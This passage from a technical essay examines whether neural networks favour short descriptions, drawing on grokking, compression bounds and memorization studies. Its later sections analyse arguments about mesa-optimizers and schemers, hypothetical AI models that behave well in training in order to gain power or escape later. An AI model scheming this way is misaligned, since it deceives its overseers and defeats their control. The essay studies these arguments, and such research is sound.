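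The close match is good evidence that networks trade off ease of learning against accuracy. It's weaker evidence that they find short programs, since the team estimated description length from how quickly the same kind of network learned each feature. A rule with a very short program would count as complex if the network needed many examples to learn it. The experiments also used only small, plain networks on artificial images. They tested which feature a network relied on but didn't test whether it stored exceptions efficiently.

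### Short solutions that training misses

Grokking gives clear cases of networks that fit their data with a needlessly long solution. In the division experiment by Power and colleagues, the training half of the table had 4,656 answers of 6.6 bits each, so storing them one by one would take about 31,000 bits. A short program for division could replace the list, but the network began to generalize only about 100,000 steps after fitting its training data, and other networks never did.

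Editing an image classifier to remove random labels it had memorized raised its accuracy on new images, but this is less clear evidence. It shows that the classifier was more complicated than a good rule needed to be. It doesn't show that a shorter perfect fit existed, because any perfect fit to the training data had to contain those labels.

To test whether failures came from the training objective or from the search, Abudy and colleagues started with networks that were already correct. They tested four other artificial languages in addition to the parentheses and the fragment of English described earlier. The table shows how far test loss was above the optimum after an evolutionary search changed the networks' units, connections and weights.

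| Language | Penalty on description length | Penalty on absolute weights | Penalty on squared weights | Only a cap on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a and b, as in "aaabbb" | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal runs of a, b and c | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Balanced parentheses and brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
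| Nested additions, as in "((1+1)+1)" | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| A fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The small negative value is possible because the test covers only strings up to a certain length. Penalizing description length gave the best or tied for best result for every language, and did so again when the team fixed the architecture and let only the weights change. The standard penalties often moved the search away from a correct solution it already had.

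The shortest description was sometimes only approximately correct. For parentheses and brackets, the search replaced the perfect network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits. The shorter network needed only 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so the total description length fell by 243 bits, but its test loss was 2% above the optimum.

The team also tried gradient descent on the three languages for which this was possible. Test loss rose for all three under either weight penalty and barely changed without one. The penalized runs used a single penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might have raised the loss less. For balanced parentheses without a penalty, the description of the weights grew from 148 to 4,876 bits, although test loss rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Gradient steps turn simple fractions into long decimals even when the function hardly changes, so much of this growth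 is probably not memorized content.

Gradient descent can't use the code from Abudy's team, but Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, constructed a description-length objective for transformers that changes smoothly with the weights. They proved that minimizing this kind of objective compresses any dataset as well as any other two-part code, up to a constant, as the model's memory and running time grow. On an algorithmic task, the objective favored a compact, hand-built solution that generalized well, but standard training methods failed to find such a solution from random starting weights.

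### Small weights, flat minima and short codes

Having small weights or sitting at a flat minimum is not the same as having a short description, though researchers often take either as a sign of a simple solution. A minimum is flat when the loss rises only slowly around it, which means the loss curvature there is low. For example, consider a network with two weights that computes w₂ × max(w₁x, 0). All three settings below give the same output for every x. The curvature is for squared error on one example with input 1 and label 1, in the direction where the loss rises fastest.

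| w₁ | w₂ | Sum of squared weights | Curvature | Length when written as fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Short |
| 10 | 1/10 | 100.01 | 200.02 | Short |
| 1117/1000 | 1000/1117 | 2.05 | 4.10 | Long |

The middle setting looks far more complicated than the other two when measured by norm or curvature, but the last setting looks far more complicated when measured by description length. The function is the same in all three settings, so norm, curvature and description length all depend partly on how the network represents it.

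Flatness is connected to code length because rounding a weight in a flat direction doesn't raise the loss much. If the curvature is a quarter as high, the rounding can be twice as coarse, which saves one bit. But a flat solution may still need many weights. The curvature also depends on the data, and a direction that matters only for one memorized passage can look flat when averaged over many texts. The curvature-based edits to language models relied on this effect.

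Musat proved a stronger connection for the norm in networks that repeat their layers and take weights from a fixed grid. Suppose training minimizes the prediction loss plus a penalty on the norm, and the penalty's strength grows with the logarithm of the length of the shortest two-part code. The solution that minimizes this total gives a two-part code, and the ratio of its length to the shortest possible length approaches 1 as tasks become more complex. In this sense, ordinary weight decay could favor nearly shortest solutions if training reaches the global minimum. Penalties on the weights may have worked badly for Abudy's networks partly because those networks could use weights of any precision.

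### Must a short fit predict well?

Even if training did find the shortest fit, that wouldn't by itself explain why the network predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that many researchers who have recently tried to explain this observe that training prefers some perfect fits to others, call the preferred fits simple, and then assume that simple fits are better. Since the classical theorems apply to simple classes of functions and not to single simple functions, Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the word "simple" makes the last step look better supported than it is.

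*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a learner working modulo 19 who observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to guess f(0). The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits just as well and gives 9. The first function belongs to the class of functions of the form ax + b, and the second to the class of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Both classes contain 361 functions, so their size is no reason to prefer the first answer. The classical theorems apply equally to both classes. They limit overfitting once a learner has chosen a small class, but they don't determine which one to choose.

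Description length doesn't settle the matter, because one can design a language in which the second formula is shorter. Counting parameters doesn't settle it either, since, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, the functions sin(ax) have only one parameter but form a class with infinite VC dimension.

Compression bounds partly answer this question because they apply to the particular network that training found. A basic bound for networks that fit all n training examples has a short proof.

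1. Choose a code before looking at the data, and let L be the length in bits of a function in this code.
2. A function with true error e fits n independent examples with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most 2.718^(−en).
3. Allow each function a share δ/2^L of a small total failure probability δ. In a code where no codeword is the start of another, these shares add up to at most δ.
4. With probability at least 1 − δ, every perfect fit then satisfies e ≤ (0.693 L + ln(1/δ)) / n.

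For 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, the bound gives these values:

| Length of the perfect fit | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 1.4% |
| 10,000 bits | 14% |
| 62,000 bits | 86% |
| 166,000 bits | No limit below 100% |

The last row is the length needed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels, for which no useful guarantee is possible. The bound counts the bits used to store memorized exceptions as heavily as those used to encode the rule. Storing the 2,500 exceptions in the earlier CIFAR-10 example takes about 22,000 bits and adds 31 percentage points to the bound, although memorizing them may do little harm on new images.

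Lotfi and co-authors used more refined bounds of this kind to guarantee error rates below 100% for real image classifiers. Their method must produce networks that both fit the data and compress well, so the results show that such networks exist and that training can find them. A network trained in the ordinary way may have no comparably short code.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if the data have fits that are short in the chosen code. Lotfi's team justifies assuming that such fits exist by pointing to the structure in real datasets, which is a further assumption about the world. The objection is correct, and the bound is closely related to the classical theorems, because at most 2^L functions can have codes of length L. But once someone has found a short fit in a code chosen beforehand, the guarantee requires only that new examples come from the same source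 as the training data, not that the world is simple. The bound can therefore explain why a short fit predicts well, but not why one exists or why training finds it.

Ebtekar and colleagues answer the objection about language differently. They measure a program's length relative to the information a learner already has, rather than in absolute terms. For someone who knows *Hamlet* by heart, the title specifies the whole text, while someone without a copy needs a much longer description. Their ideal learner considers all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. They prove that another predictor can outperform it only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains information about the data. In the modulo 19 example, the second formula contains the numbers 4, 8 and 11, which come from the observations.

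This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but the ideal learner can't be computed. The theorem also compares predictors with one another and doesn't guarantee that any of them will have low error. There is some evidence that leading AI systems approximate the ideal, but Ebtekar and colleagues regard it as preliminary.

A more modest reply is that the preference for simplicity suits particular kinds of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss Robert Batterman and James Woodward's argument that photographs have specific statistical regularities that deep networks are good at using. They also cite Damien Teney and co-authors, who trace the preference to the commonly used ReLU units and find it nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data.

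## What does memorization say about which hidden algorithms training favours?

Training scores a network's outputs and leaves open which algorithm produces them. Some AI safety researchers worry that a network could learn to run its own search, considering possible plans or outputs and picking whichever scores best on an objective stored in its weights. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one its developers intended. In one example, developers train an agent to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red objects would do as well in training as one that seeks doors, but in a maze with blue doors it would head for other red objects. Performance in training can't distinguish the two agents, so arguments about which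 one to expect often appeal to simplicity.

### Search as compression

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a search procedure can compress many stored answers. Suppose a network must output the path through one long maze with 10,000 forks. Storing every left or right turn takes 10,000 bits. A program that solves any maze might take only 2,000, so a training process that strongly favored short descriptions could produce a general maze solver from a single maze. They therefore expect pressure for short descriptions to favor mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that run a search themselves. The solver is slower than stored answers because it has to explore dead ends, so they expect pressure for fast computation to favor storing the answers.

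They add a toy model of how varied the task is. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the range of remaining solutions. It can spend f(x) of them on a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation, and divide the rest among N situations that need unrelated answers. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. If P is 1,000 and each bit of search costs 50, spending everything on search gives every situation 20 bits. Spending everything on stored answers gives 100 bits each for 10 situations but only 1 bit each for 1,000. Search wins once there are more than 50 situations, much as a rule beats a memorized list above the critical dataset size in grokking.

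Grokking supports the general idea that a compact procedure can replace a memorized list, but the procedure needn't be a search. The network that learned modular addition uses a formula with sines and cosines. It scores all 113 possible answers and outputs the best one, but every classifier scores its possible answers this way, and Hubinger and colleagues don't generally count classifiers as optimizers. They acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes the prediction hard to test.

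### What stored text shows about these pressures

Most memorized text is poor evidence about whether a model has learned to search. No planning procedure would reproduce the wording of *Harry Potter*, so a model that stores it may still be under strong pressure to keep descriptions short. Hubinger and colleagues make the same exception for a classifier trained on random noise, because they don't expect compression to help it.

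They also argue that a model of limited size has to perform as well as it can within that size, which favors compressed solutions. This applies to large language models, which can't store most of their training text. But this pressure favors any pattern that many texts share, and models can still memorize rare facts and whole books.

Answers that a model could derive from what it has already stored are more informative. For example, Wu and colleagues' model had memorized who each person's mother was, which was enough to name a mother's child. It could have searched its stored pairs for the mother's name, which would avoid storing each pair in both directions. But it usually failed to name the child, even after training on this task with other pairs, so it had not learned a reliable way to search its memory. Longer training might have changed this.

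Limited computing time may be part of the reason. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a search that needs more steps than those layers allow can't finish before the model produces the next token, even if the search algorithm is simple to describe. Retrieving a stored answer needs fewer steps. Hubinger and colleagues expected networks to learn search more easily if they can save intermediate results and return to them. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering can do this, so tests of immediate recall may underestimate how much they search.

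### Would the same argument predict overfitting?

A more specific worry is that training will produce schemers, models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out a counting argument for expecting them. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a model to scheme, whereas a model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training should be more likely to produce one unless something else favours the alternatives.

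Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks always overfit. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions give arbitrary answers to new sums. If training picked one at random, the network would get about one in 20,000 new sums right, but real networks generalize.

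Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and co-authors rewarded classifiers for failing on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of test examples right, when guessing would give 50% and ordinary training reached 98.5%. Unlike the random-label experiments, this shows that such functions exist even when there is a good rule to learn, and that ordinary training avoids them.

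Belrose and Pope give a second parody of the claim that schemers are simpler. They say overfitting should be simpler than generalizing, because an overfitted network could give the same answer to every new input. This parody is weaker, because such a network still has to store its training answers. Storing the answers to the 992 sums takes about 14,200 bits, far more than a short program for addition.

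### Counting weights instead of functions

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger objected that the essay counts functions when it should count programs, or settings of a network's weights. Suppose some data points lie on a line. Only one function is that line, while countless others pass through the points but differ from the line elsewhere. Many programs compute the line, however, because any amount of irrelevant code can be added to the shortest one.

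Another commenter suggested treating the network as a one-megabyte file, or 8 million bits. In the addition example, a file that stores the 992 answers has about 14,200 fixed bits, and the rest are free, whatever the file does on new sums. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, a file that contains it has about 13,200 more free bits, so there are about 2^13,200 times as many files with the rule as with the list. Each bit saved doubles the number of possible files, so counting programs amounts to favoring short descriptions.

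This way of counting agrees with the random-label results. Random labels follow no short rule, so every file that fits them has to contain the list and should fail on new images, as the networks did. With true labels, files with a good rule far outnumber files with the list, and the networks generalized. Counting functions instead predicts failure in both cases, which is wrong for true labels.

Madhow and Wang proved a related result for actual networks. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all settings that fit the training data. Suppose the network has D layers of W units, and a smaller one with d layers of w units would be enough to compute the true function. With n examples, the random network's error is at most about

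w × d × W × D / n

up to constants and logarithms. The proof copies the small network into a corner of the large one and switches off the remaining units. Weights that lead out of those units can then take any value. If W is 1,000 and w is 10, this leaves about 99% of the weights in a typical layer free, so a huge share of the possible settings compute nearly the right function.

The theorem also covers wrong labels. The proof adds a narrow spike to the small network for each wrong label, so the compact solution is a rule with stored exceptions. But the guarantee weakens quickly, because its bound on the error grows with W times the share of wrong labels. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% wrong labels, the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

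Experiments also suggest that overfitted solutions occupy less of the space of weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated how likely random starting weights are to land close enough to a trained network to behave almost identically. The probability was smaller for a poisoned image classifier than for a normal one. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate was 1 in 10^360,000,000, equivalent to a description of 1.2 billion bits. Storing the weights at 16 bits each would take less than half as many bits, so the method greatly overstates the length of the shortest description, although it may still rank networks correctly.

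In grokking, networks generalize long after they fit their training data. This shows that training doesn't simply sample from the weights that fit the data, because networks should then generalize as soon as they fit it. The starting weights also matter, since networks that began with the rule for addition kept it when trained on datasets too small for other networks to learn it.

Hubinger also suggested that larger networks are more biased towards simplicity, because speed matters less when more computation is available. This fits with larger networks generalizing better. But larger language models also memorize more text, and in Song and Ye's experiments it was often the larger networks that memorized before generalizing. Size seems to make both memorizing and generalizing solutions easier to reach.

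### What the reply leaves open

The overfitting analogy is a valid objection to counting functions. Hubinger's reply avoids this objection but doesn't establish that schemers are likely. Memorized lists do poorly under Hubinger's way of counting because they get longer with every training example. A schemer wouldn't need such a list, since it could use the same general skills as an honest model and differ only in its goal. So the evidence that training favours rules over lists doesn't show which of two equally general algorithms it would favour.

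Answering that would require comparing how many weight settings produce each kind of model. Hubinger accepts counting weight settings in principle but thinks researchers don't understand them well enough to do it. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, uses a classic puzzle to explain why it matters what one counts. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one draws the chord. The post still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train a system. That seems right, and for overfitting, experiments could at least show which count works better.

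Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of one argument for scheming can't justify such a low estimate, but they also give other reasons, including that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, while a schemer must change its behavior abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. Memorized exceptions, such as the wrong sums in Du's addition model, show that training can overcome this bias. But training rewarded the model for those exceptions, and it wouldn't directly reward a schemer for behavior that never occurs in training.

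### How much can a few bits matter?

People who argue that simplicity favours schemers often claim that a schemer's goal can be shorter, because it can be whichever goal is easiest to encode. Carlsmith estimates that this would save at most about a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. If the model uses 1% of its parameters to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, so even a goal that took one parameter would save less than a million.

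Even this estimate is probably far too high, since a capable schemer also has to understand honesty. A goal then only needs to point to a concept the model already has. Carlsmith supposes there are 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, so an efficient pointer takes 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a schemer could save at most about 50 parameters on an average pointer, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

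The capacity measurements make the saving look even smaller. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, 50 bits would fit in 14 to 25 parameters, enough to store about 17 tokens of an unfamiliar novel at three bits per token. Freeing that much space could hardly improve a model's performance, so the measurements support Carlsmith on the question of space.

A stored passage lowers the training loss whenever the text recurs, whereas two goals that lead to identical behavior in training give the same loss, so even a weak preference for simplicity could decide between them. If training chose solutions in proportion to the number of weight settings that produce them, each bit saved in specifying a goal would double its odds. Saving 50 bits would multiply the odds by about 10^15, regardless of the model's size. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way. If it did, the saving would restate the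 counting argument, since singling out one goal among 2^50 takes 50 bits.

Experiments by Marty and colleagues suggest that real preferences are less sharp, at least in small networks. In their digit task, shape would be ahead of color by 50 bits about 60 images beyond the predicted switching point. If each bit doubled the odds, networks would switch from color to shape almost at once, but they switched gradually. This is only indirect evidence about goals, partly because a network can use both features together.

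It is also unclear which code the 50 bits should be measured in. A goal that is short in a programming language may take many weights to represent, and Belrose would be shocked if networks' preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Carlsmith points out that if training strongly favoured the shortest goal, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the shortest, then training on an unrelated task such as collecting gold coins should still produce a model with that goal. Carlsmith doubts this, and suggests that concepts which matter during training may be easier to turn into goals. That could make the intended goal easier to learn too.
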